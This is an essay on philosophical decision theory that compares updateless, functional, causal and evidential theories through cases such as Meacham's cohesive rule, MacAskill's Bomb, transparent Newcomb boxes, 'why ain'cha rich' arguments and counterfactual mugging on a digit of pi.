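Meacham reaches a conclusion like Gauthier's without relying on dispositions or intentions. He starts from a case that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne devised. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she takes each one and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would take a large finite number and stop.

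Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the theory she follows. Meacham objects that a case in which she can bind herself is a different case, because it gives her extra options. One might equally excuse bad advice to a man fleeing Death because he would have done better with a coin whose result Death couldn't predict. But he has no such coin, just as Eve has no way to bind herself. A theory could still give Eve better advice, because she can stop without binding herself beforehand.

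The rule he sketches, *cohesive decision theory*, is to do what one would have bound oneself to do. Let a strategy s assign an act to every decision problem a person could face, where a problem consists of her probabilities, her values and her options. Its score is

$$C(s)=\sum_w P_0(w:s)\,u_0(w),$$

where P₀(w : s) is the initial probability of world w on the supposition that she follows s, and u₀ gives her initial values. One can read the supposition causally or evidentially. She then does whatever the best strategy assigns to her present problem. This is a form of updateless choice, and Meacham stresses that it requires no willpower and no earlier resolution, unlike a later proposal of Gauthier's. It therefore covers a hitchhiker who had never given a thought to deserts until her car broke down.

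People have asked Meacham why it is reasonable for a person to act on her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by present probabilities, the objection assumes its conclusion. If the question is why we should accept the cohesive rule at all, he answers that it gives the intuitively correct advice in enough cases. This avoids Leong's charge of circularity, because Meacham uses the average to state the rule, not to argue for it. But the rule's support then depends on our verdicts about cases, and the blackmail victim is evidence against it for anyone who shares Schwarz's verdict.

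Meacham himself mentions an awkward case for the rule. A woman with a drinking problem would enjoy the company at a bar, but she expects she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so according to the rule she should go. The rule ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them, regardless of how likely she is to fail.

### What a designer would build

Another defence of paying the driver and refusing the blackmailer is to imagine an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. As in Demski's argument about thinking ahead, she has not yet ruled out any world when she designs the agent. If drivers and blackmailers can tell what the agent would do, she will want it to pay drivers and refuse blackmailers.

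Schwarz accepts that this is a sensible question but doubts that it supports functional decision theory. For one thing, the answer depends on the environment, since somebody might punish agents who follow the theory. A commenter replied that no decision theory can protect an agent from someone who punishes it for having that theory, which seems fair.

Schwarz makes another point that is harder to answer. The engineer can get the behaviour she wants by changing what the agent desires and leaving its decision theory alone. If Donald is so proud that he would rather have both himself and Stormy suffer than give in to her, refusing is his best act by ordinary causal reasoning, and Stormy won't blackmail him, just as she wouldn't blackmail a follower of functional decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone, each will stay silent if she cares about the other's sentence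 as much as her own. Schwarz says he would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

The same method works for the hitchhiker. If she would mind breaking her word more than losing $1,000, she will pay in town, and the driver can see that she will. She doesn't need to consider the worlds in which he left her behind. Evolution may have made people mind breaking their word this much, which would explain why paying the driver seems so natural.

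Changing an agent's desires is less precise than changing its decision rule. To refuse a demand for $100,000 when ruin costs $1,000,000, Donald must dislike submitting more than he would dislike losing $900,000, and he will then refuse even a blackmailer who would have approached him whatever he was like. An engineer who can choose the agent's rule could make it refuse only where refusing deters blackmail. Still, Schwarz needs to show only that two agents with the same useful behaviour can have different decision theories. If so, the engineer's success doesn't show which of them chooses correctly, and it gives an agent with neither the rule nor the dislike of submitting no reason to refuse.

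### Rationality at one moment

Most of these arguments treat the woman in the desert and the woman in town as one agent carrying out one plan. Brian Hedden denies that rationality requires this unity. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that what attitudes a person ought to have at one time does not directly depend on her attitudes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes play the same role as her beliefs about other people's. The article covers only belief, but his later book, as quoted in Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, holds that *all* requirements of rationality concern a single time.

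One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We only need to know the Los Angeles duplicate's evidence to know what she should believe when she learns something new, even if philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. Hedden also thinks that being rational means being sensible given one's perspective, which consists of one's present mental state, so the past matters only through its effects on that state.

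DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies this view to updateless choice. He treats the earlier and later woman as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one to pay, she should. But merely intending that the later one will pay doesn't bind her, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. People do carry out plans to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret, but DiGiovanni thinks they do so because habit and conscience make it attractive at the time.

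Joe Carlsmith asked why, if the woman in the desert would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm unless she paid, she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay in town. DiGiovanni answers with an analogy. The woman's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the woman herself does, meets her and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. The mother has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks the woman in town has no more reason than her mother.

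The analogy usefully removes the promise and the driver's benefit. But as DiGiovanni tells the story, the rescue never depended on what the mother would do. Suppose the driver had rescued the daughter only because he predicted that her mother would burn the money. A defender of paying will still say that the mother should burn it, and DiGiovanni will still say that the rescue is over, so moving the decision from the person rescued to her mother changes neither side's view.

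Other philosophers dispute Hedden's starting point. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rational requirements govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that there may be such requirements if they derive from more basic ones about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement that spans time, that people fill in the details of their partial plans. Even if that is right, the requirement would not apply to a hitchhiker who never made a plan.

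If Hedden is right, the woman in town owes nothing special to her earlier self, but she may still be able to choose updatelessly. Meacham prefers to read the initial probabilities as the ones a person *ought* to have if she had no evidence. They need not be anyone's past opinions, so the woman could consult them in town, at a single moment, and use them to rank whole policies. DiGiovanni blocks this with a separate claim, that an agent can win or lose only from her own perspective, which includes everything she now knows. He accuses those who judge policies by the prior of begging the question, but they can make the same complaint about his claim.

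## A visible bomb and a very reliable predictor

The hitchhiker learns what the driver predicted by arriving in town. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Schwarz discusses, the chooser also learns the prediction before choosing, because both boxes are transparent. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1,000,000 if a demon predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

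Suppose the demon is right 99% of the time and the chooser does the same thing whatever she sees. Taking only the right-hand box then averages $990,000 and taking both averages $11,000, as in the original problem. But she sees what is in the right-hand box before she chooses. If it is full, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If it is empty, she is choosing between nothing and $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and so does an evidential decision theorist. If the evidential decision theorist couldn't see inside, she would take only the right-hand box, because doing so would be evidence that it was full. Once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them.

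Taking the single box is therefore better only on average over everything she might have seen. About one time in a hundred, someone who acts on that average will see that the right-hand box is empty, take it anyway and get nothing.

### An error rate of one in a trillion trillion

The philosopher William MacAskill built a case around this kind of bad luck in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A woman faces two open boxes and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Taking Left costs nothing, but she can see a live bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. It made one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. The woman is the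 last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

Let D be the dollar value she places on avoiding such a death. She would take Left if she saw that it was empty, so her policies differ only in what she does if she sees a bomb.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Ex-ante average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty and free: $0 | Left holds the bomb and she dies: −D | −D × 10⁻²⁴ |
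| Take Right | Left holds the bomb and she pays: −$100 | Left is empty and free: $0 | about −$100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless D, the dollar value she places on avoiding this death, exceeds about 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If D is a trillion dollars, the policy saves her $100 and carries an expected loss of a trillionth of a dollar. So the updateless choice is Left. Once she has seen the bomb, the error rate no longer matters, because she can avoid a loss of D by paying $100 to take Right. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take Right.

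Some of the horror at taking Left may come from doubting the story. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought it more likely that the woman was misinformed about the predictor. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the predictor just tossed a coin. A policy of taking Left then carries a one in two million chance of death, and its average is worse than that of taking Right if D is more than about $200 million. Few people could be sure enough of any predictor to rule that chance out. To set such doubts aside, we can replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and suppose the predictor errs one time in a hundred. A policy of taking Left now costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99, but a woman who sees the fine in the box loses $900 more by taking Left. The disagreement remains, although fewer people would call her insane for taking Left.

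Bomb is another case in which updating differs from ceasing to care about ruled-out worlds. Suppose the agent assigns zero value to every world in which she sees no bomb, and keeps the prior weights of the other worlds. Left is then better if she scores death as −D and an ordinary life as zero, but Right is better if she scores death as zero and an ordinary life as D. If she instead maximizes conditional expectation, she takes Right on either scale.

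### What the simulation sees

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not say what the predictor showed the simulated woman. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it took that box, as anyone would. The predictor then forecast Left, so a bomb can be there only by mistake. The real woman's response to the bomb does not affect the prediction, so everyone agrees that the best policy is to take Right.

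If the simulation saw a bomb, the real woman can't be sure she isn't the simulation. As in the simulated version of counterfactual mugging, a woman who cares only about herself has nothing at stake if she is the simulation. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she takes Right. The commenter added that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". Someone replied that even a selfish woman would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that she had not done so. The commenter did not know how to show her that she was wrong to take Right.

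We can avoid both readings by supposing that the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb, without creating anyone who, for all she knows, could be her.

### How functional decision theory reaches Left

MacAskill's target is functional decision theory, the theory on which the hitchhiker pays the driver. He compares it with its rivals by writing all three in the same form. Let S be a state of the world and U(A, S) the value of doing act A in that state. The value of A is then

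$$\text{evidential: }\sum_S P(S\mid A)\,U(A,S)$$

$$\text{causal: }\sum_S P(S\backslash A)\,U(A,S)$$

$$\text{functional: }\sum_S P(S\dagger A)\,U(A,S).$$

The first probability is conditional on her doing A. The second reflects what she thinks A would cause. The third is the probability that S would hold if her algorithm, the procedure that turns her information into a choice, output A in this situation. If it output "Left", the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. If it output "Right", the bomb would be there and she would have to pay $100. She therefore prefers the free empty box and takes Left, even though she can see the bomb in it.

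Schwarz finds this odd as an account of what would happen if she took the box, since anyone who takes a box with a bomb in it gets a bomb. He proposes removing from the theory any claim about what would happen if she acted, and considering only what would be the case if functional decision theory recommended the act.

That supposition is hard to make sense of. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing that some mathematics is false. Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz notes that, by that standard, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no method for handling such suppositions and call this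 an open problem.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor can beat chance without running anything like the chooser's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor only needs to know whether the chooser is Scottish or English. Functional decision theory seems to treat this as a mere correlation, and so to favour taking both boxes. MacAskill doubts, too, that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign where ours doesn't and leaves it out where ours does. We could say that it computes the negative of each sum, or that it computes the same sums in a different notation, and he thinks nothing about the machine makes one description more correct than the other.

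The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes these complaints further in *Functional Decision Theory*, posted on 29 June 2026, and concludes that the theory has definite implications in almost no case. One reader replied that philosophers of mind have proposed tests for when two systems carry out the same computation, and that on David Chalmers's test the two calculators would differ only in their labels.

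Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, agrees that the missing account of these suppositions is a grave difficulty. He regards functional decision theory as an umbrella term and prefers to defend updateless decision theory. He can state exactly the sense in which updateless decision theory is supposed to be best, which is that its policies have the highest expected value by its own prior. The figures for Bomb can be calculated from an error rate, without imagining false mathematics. The complaints about algorithms therefore count against functional decision theory as a general theory, but they don't weaken the ex-ante case for Left.

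### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's main objection does bear on that case. He proposes a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that a person who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would give her should choose the act that gives her the most. She doesn't need expected values, because nothing is uncertain. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should respect this principle, and functional decision theory doesn't. A careful reasoner may never be completely certain about matters of fact, but he says he could write a very similar principle for people who are nearly certain.

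The principle also implies that the woman who hears "tails" should keep her $100 and that the hitchhiker in town should keep her $1,000. It is updateful choice in the special case where the evidence rules out every world but one. Many people will find it more obvious than any argument for or against it, so it is a good statement of what the refuser believes. But it is weak as an argument against someone who favours Left, for the same reason that the ex-ante average is weak as an argument against a refuser. Demski makes this point about the word "maximise". An advocate of Left could say that people who take Right fail to maximise expected utility as it stood at the start.

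Demski compares the objection to criticising a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a person who would take Left will do better than a person who would take Right. If she then finds a bomb, he thinks she is like a gambler who has lost a bet at those odds and complains that it was a bad bet. Another member of the institute's staff used the example of a plane crash, after which nobody calls the passengers foolish for boarding.

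These comparisons support having been someone who takes Left more than they support the woman's taking it now. The gambler has already lost and the passengers are already in the air, but she can still pay $100 and live. A closer comparison would be a traveller who learns at the gate that her plane will crash. Buying the ticket was sensible, but that gives her no reason to board.

Demski replies, as he does about Omega, that we should judge people by how they deal with the whole decision problem. He holds that anyone who states a problem should have in mind a predictable way of putting people into it, which he calls its "construction". MacAskill's story has a construction because it mentions the predictor's error rate, which makes the probability of a bomb almost zero for anyone who would take Left. If MacAskill had said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, Demski would consider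 that a different problem, but a causal decision theorist would not.

In game theory, one can draw the construction as a tree with a single player, where the best strategy is the one with the highest expected value from the root. Game theorists often also require that a strategy remain the best one from every later point in the tree, and Demski describes updateless decision theory as what remains without this requirement. This makes the dispute precise but doesn't settle it, because both sides can accept the same tree. The woman can agree that she was very unlikely to reach her branch and still ask why she should follow the strategy that was best from the root rather than choose what is best from where she is now.

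MacAskill also objected that judging by the prior would make people ignore what they learn. Someone whose prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches, but who has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever she turns out to like, since she can act differently after different discoveries. He is right. The regrouping that worked for the umbrella works here too, because how much she enjoys her lunch doesn't depend on what she would have ordered if her tastes had been different.

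### A bet that she loses

The employee who mentioned the plane crash also argued that Guaranteed Payoffs costs its followers money. Suppose a good predictor offers a woman a bet on her call of a fair coin toss, staking $2 against her $1. She may demand her winnings if she wins, and may either pay or back out if she loses. The predictor pays her only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. The bet has no other effect on her life.

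A policy of paying earns her $2 half the time and costs her $1 the other half, an average gain of 50 cents, while a policy of backing out earns her nothing. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails. She is now certain that paying costs $1 and backing out costs nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. But if she decides this way, she can never win such a bet either.

This case has the structure of counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, except that the woman accepted the bet. That makes paying feel more natural, but it also gives her an ordinary reason to pay, since she arguably owes the dollar. Under MacAskill's principle, she can still make such bets if she hands the dollar to a third party before the toss or signs a contract, and most people who bet with strangers do something similar. But she can't profit from the bet when the predictor has nothing to rely on except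 how she will choose after losing. This is a real disadvantage, though she bears it before she knows the result. The employee himself thought that moving from considering only what one's act causes to considering everything connected with it needed justification, and that the case for doing so had been less compelling than he would like.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which the person has already received the benefit. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes a person only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg, and its forecasts are 99.9% accurate. A woman has now been awake for thirty years. The policy of cutting off her leg has the better average, provided that she values waking much more than a leg. Like the hitchhiker in town, and unlike the woman looking at the bomb, she has probably gained from being the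 sort of person who would follow such a policy. Yet few people will think she should cut off her leg. If they still think that the hitchhiker should pay, their reason may be that the hitchhiker promised to and the price is modest, since the two policies are otherwise so alike.

### Whose followers do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory largely by pointing to its results. They say that in the problem with transparent boxes, its followers almost always see a full box, while followers of causal and evidential decision theory almost always see an empty one. They think that people who hold any of these theories should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory. They add that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

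MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world the daughter lives in. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope she followed another theory. It also depends on what the parent knows. If a long-dead predictor has filled some opaque boxes and the father doesn't know what is in them, he should hope his daughter takes only one. If he has peeked, he should hope she takes both, whatever he saw. A father watching the woman in front of the bomb would certainly hope she takes Right. The appeal to parents therefore favours functional decision theory only while the parent hasn't yet ruled out any possible worlds.

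He also distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to choose. Checkmate decides who wins at chess, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, one can assess characters and acts separately by their expected effects. It might be best to be someone who would take Left, yet still be correct to take Right when the bomb is there. Demski rejects this separation because he holds that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should consist of the best acts. He also repeats that causal and evidential theorists would often choose to give up their own theories for later problems, but Parfit's answer about self-effacing theories also applies here.

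According to Schwarz, which theory's followers do better depends on which people one compares. If two people both see a full right-hand box, or both see an empty one, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. Among everyone who enters the demon's experiment, those who take only the right-hand box do far better, because more of them find it full. A commenter objected that causal decision theory does better only in unlikely situations. Schwarz accepted this about averages over a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. He admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

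Schwarz also describes a man who will be miserable if he has children. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. If he follows functional decision theory, he therefore has children and is miserable, even though he already knows that he exists. A causal decision theorist in his position has no children and lives a better life. A commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned alike, but Schwarz intended the link between father and son to be only probable, so the story needs just the two of them.

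### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers have argued about such comparisons since the 1970s, mostly over the original problem with the opaque box. David Lewis named the argument after the taunt that people who take one box might direct at those who take both: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version, from *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012). They argue that taking one box is foreseeably better, because everyone can see that people who take one box get more on average than people who take both. They conclude that causal decision theory commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

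Causal theorists answer that the two groups had different opportunities. Anyone who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while everyone who left with $1,000 had to choose between that and nothing. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares the argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, describes a two-boxer who concludes that the symptom of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth she ends up with. By that measure, someone who collects a million already in the box deserves no credit for it.

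Arntzenius (2007) dismisses the taunt in *No Regrets* and presents a case where evidential decision theorists are the ones who end up poorer. In it, a person can bet on either of two baseball teams, the Yankees or the Red Sox.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win or lose. If it tells her that she will win, then under evidential decision theory a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2, so she bets on the Red Sox. If it tells her that she will lose, the Yankees bet is worth −$2 and the Red Sox bet −$1, so she again bets on the Red Sox. She therefore loses 70 cents a game on average. A causal decision theorist bets on the Yankees, because her bet cannot affect which team wins, and gains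 70 cents a game on average.

The Red Sox bettor does better than the Yankees bettor among those who hear "win" and also among those who hear "lose". She does worse overall because she hears "win" for only one bet in ten, while the Yankees bettor hears it for nine in ten. As with the hitchhiker, what she learns depends on her policy, so choosing the best act for each piece of news doesn't give her the best policy.

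Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. According to Schwarz, Ahmed also argues that a result is foreseeable only if the chooser can foresee it from her evidence when she decides. A person who hears that she will win can foresee that the Red Sox bet will pay her more. Schwarz agrees that in this sense evidential decision theorists never foreseeably do worse. But then Ahmed is measuring rules by their evidential expected value at the time of choice, which is the standard evidential decision theory already uses. The fact that one-boxers visibly end up rich over many rounds no longer helps his case, since the Yankees bettors visibly do too.

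Schwarz concludes that these arguments always beg the question, because each side has its own idea of when two people face the same choice. These are the winners in Newcomb's problem under each of the three ideas.

| People who face the same choice | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters the experiment | Those who take one box | Those who take one box |
| Everyone with the same information | Those who take one box | Those who take both |
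| Everyone with the same contents in the boxes | Those who take both | Those who take both |

Functional decision theorists seem to want the first comparison, Ahmed wants the second, and Schwarz wants the third, though all three can agree on how much money everyone made. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his choice.

### A prize on the side that did not come up

Ian Wells published another case against the evidentialists in 2019. In the first of its two stages, an evidential decision theorist pays to restrict her options in the second, because she foresees that she would otherwise choose badly by her present standards. Ahmed replied in 2020 that comparing her with a causal theorist is unfair, because each knows which theory she will follow later, and so they begin with different evidence. Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can say this, because the evidence also differs in Newcomb's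 problem, where the one-boxer expects a full opaque box and the two-boxer expects an empty one.

Weatherson's own case avoids the complaint. A woman sees how a fair coin landed and then announces "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted her strategy but hasn't seen the coin hears her announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If the coin landed heads, "down" earns her nothing, and "up" earns 40 units if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it doesn't. If it landed tails, "up" earns 28 if the demon is right and 40 if it is wrong, and "down" earns 44 if the demon is right and nothing if it is wrong.

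Everybody says "up" on heads. On tails, an evidential decision theorist expects the demon to have foreseen her answer. She says "down" because she expects to get 44 if her answer reveals that the coin landed tails, but only 34 on average if she says "up" and the demon has to guess. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's causal theory says "up" on tails as well. The demon learns nothing from her answer and has to guess, so she is equally likely to get 40, 400, 28 or 40, an average of 127.

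By the logic of "why ain'cha rich?", Gallow's theory wins, but only because of the 400, which the woman can get only on heads. If that prize were less than 60, the evidentialist would have the better average. The two theories disagree only about what to say on tails, and the heads prize doesn't affect either theory's answer there. Weatherson calls this a coincidence and concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot coherently use the argument. He thinks his case makes it more probable, but does not prove, that the same is true of everyone who judges a choice by the outcomes that are still possible.

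An updateless chooser wouldn't call it a coincidence. She says "up" on tails to hide what she says on heads, and if the heads prize fell below 60 she would switch to "down". She can consistently point to her better average, because she has always let the ruled-out prize affect her choice. Weatherson says his example doesn't count against theorists such as Ben Levinstein and Soares, who reject the restriction to what can still happen. He thinks other arguments do count against them, especially in cases where a reliable predictor has visibly made a mistake.

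### Whether any measure is neutral

Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally that any definition of good performance precise enough to rank decision theories already favors some of them over others. Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni extend this point to rules of reasoning in general. They consider several meanings of "winning" and argue that none gives much guidance.

One meaning of "winning" is never following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. Nobody objects to this, but it leaves many choices unsettled. In Bomb, neither policy is certain to be worse, because a policy of taking Left does better if the predictor is right and a policy of taking Right does better if it is wrong. A second meaning is doing well in the long run, for example by trying several methods and keeping those that work. But this assumes that a person can always try again, and someone who takes the bomb cannot.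 A third is using what has worked before, which requires some reason to think the new case resembles the old ones. Finally, a rule might count as winning because it gives answers that already seem right, but then the answers are supporting the rule. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people have to start from principles they find compelling in themselves, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, much as they do in ethics.

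Some readers complained that nobody had claimed otherwise, at least about avoiding plans that are certain to be worse. But if the conclusion is correct, it still matters for Bomb, because Guaranteed Payoffs and the rule of maximising by the prior are both starting points of this kind, and counting money or survivors won't decide between them. People can still weigh how plausible each is, and most will find it harder to give up Guaranteed Payoffs when doing so means burning to death than when it means losing a dollar. Bentham's Bulldog adds that he knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts functional decision theory. That is some evidence against the theory, though it doesn't show which of the experts' reasons are good.

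### Cooperating with the person one used to be

A defender of Left could stop claiming that it is the rational choice. This retreat is deliberate in a proposal, posted on the forums on 8 July 2026, to treat such choices as cooperation with one's past self. The proposal renames the updateless part of the forum's decision theory "commitment theory". Commitment theory would study how a person should bind her future self to act irrationally, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational.

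The agent binds herself by resolving, as early as possible, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. The author presents this resolution as unobjectionable, since by its own terms it covers only good commitments. Someone who makes it will pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. In front of the bomb, she will work out what her earlier self would have wanted, find that a one in a trillion trillion risk was worth taking to avoid a minor cost, and take Left. The author imagines her weeping and almost grabbing the other box, then calmly taking Left because she could not live with having betrayed herself.

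This gives her a reason in the actual world. She did make the resolution and may value being loyal to it, so she needn't care about the worlds in which the box was empty. But the average no longer determines how strong her reason is. The table compared $100 with a trillion-trillionth of a death, while she has to compare her loyalty with a whole death. People do keep promises that harm them greatly, but usually because someone else is relying on them. Only her earlier self is relying on her, and that self made the resolution to avoid a small expense and would presumably be horrified by the result.

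The author leaves open whether anyone could psychologically keep the resolution this far, but says the resolution would still be worth making. If a woman makes it and then breaks it when she sees the bomb, she has either acted wrongly or merely failed to become the person she meant to be. Under commitment theory, she has let her past self down. A causal decision theorist would say that the resolution was an attempt to cause a later act, that the attempt failed, and that she is lucky it did.

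## A bet on a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces Omega's coin, which could have landed heads, with a digit of pi, which could not have been different. Omega tells the woman that it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on learning that it was even.

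The digit is 8 in every possible world, so a world in which it is odd contradicts mathematics as well as what the woman now knows. She can give such a world weight only by reasoning from the position of someone who hasn't yet calculated the digit. Paying is the better policy when that person would give an odd digit a probability of more than 1 in 101, the same threshold as for heads.

| Starting point | Probability of odd | Average from paying |
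|---|---|---|
| No idea what the digit is | 0.5 | +$4,950 |
| A hurried calculation that gave 8 | 0.01 | +$1 |
| A careful calculation that gave 8 | 0.001 | −$89.90 |
| Certainty that the digit is 8 | 0 | −$100 |

Payers and refusers agree that the coin had a one-half chance of landing heads before the toss, but the digit of pi never had a chance of being odd. Somebody who wants to choose updatelessly must therefore first say whose ignorance about the digit she will use, and whether she pays depends on that choice.

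In his exchange with Leong, Demski conceded that it seems sensible to refuse a mugging on the first digit of pi. Almost anyone who has heard of pi knows that it begins with a 3, so it is hard to find an earlier state of mind worth using to judge the bet. He said that for the fifth digit, we can't call either answer simply right or wrong. But the woman didn't know the first digit either when she was five. She should pay if her ignorance at that age counts, and refuse if only her ignorance this morning does.

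Demski also asks who would want to build an updateless agent whose prior already included the digit. Only makers who already knew how the mugging turned out, and who did not choose updatelessly about it themselves, would. Their own priors also came from somewhere, and at some stage a more rational agent must come from a less rational one.

This explains how an agent comes to have its prior, but not why it should keep acting on that prior. An engineer who builds an agent before looking up the digit builds one that pays, but if she looks it up first, she builds one that refuses. The order of these steps doesn't seem like a reason for anyone to give up $100.

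### What Omega has to predict

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the woman would have done if it were even. With a coin, Omega can take a description of her, swap "heads" for "tails" in what she has seen, and follow her reasoning from there. Nesov proposes doing the same for pi. Omega finds the place in her reasoning that supplies the digit's parity, changes "odd" to "even", leaves everything else alone and checks whether she pays. Nesov thinks this defeats the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different, because in both cases Omega only changes a piece of information in its description of her.

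A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. Omega would then ask for $100 because 0 is even, and say that it would have paid her had 0 been odd. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what a person would do in that case, because the answer depends on how somebody programmed Omega. If the prize were big enough, the commenter added, she would do best to alter herself until that program gave the answer she wanted. Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. Her knowledge that 0 is even is harder to remove from her reasoning than her knowledge of a distant digit, because she relies on it throughout her reasoning and uses the digit at only one point.

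The question has a definite answer if Omega asks only what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even, because Omega can follow her reasoning from that statement whether or not it is true. But this brings back the possibility that she is a simulation. Dai pointed out that if Omega predicts by altering a chooser's calculations, a chooser who finds that the digit is even can't tell whether it really is or Omega has tampered with the result. She should then act as if she did not know. Since the digit might be odd for all she knows, she can pay without caring about impossible worlds.

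Suppose instead that the woman checks the digit herself and is sure of her result. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the game is then undefined. If the digit is odd, checking it would have shown her that it is odd, so there is no fact about what she would have done after verifying that it was even. The post raises a different problem, which is that an updateless agent that bets on digits of pi seems to need a prior about mathematics that never changes, and it will then keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Demski, who refuses on the first digit, avoids this result by letting some mathematics into the prior, but he then needs a way to decide how much.

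### Updating on what the predictor holds fixed

One proposal is that the answer depends on the predictor's method. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example with two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the second bit is 0, Omega will ask the woman for $1. If it is 1, Omega will pay her $2, provided she would have paid on a 0. Before choosing a policy, she may look at the first bit, which matches the second 75% of the time. If she doesn't look and always pays, she gains 50 cents on average. If she looks and pays only when the first bit is 1, she gains 62.5 cents on average, because paying when the first bit is 0 loses an average of 25 cents. So she does better by learning more, as Good's theorem suggests.

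This works only if Omega holds the first bit fixed when it considers what she would have done with a different second bit. The general rule is to update on everything the predictor holds fixed, then choose the policy with the best average over whatever it varies.

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport reach the same conclusion in *Understanding Trust* with a coin of unknown bias. Every bias is equally likely at the start, and Omega shows the woman some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks her for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, provided she would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what she would have done after the practice tosses she actually saw, she should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten practice heads in a row would raise that probability to 11/12, so she should refuse. If Omega instead considers what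 she would have done after every series of practice tosses she might have seen, she should pay even after ten heads in a row.

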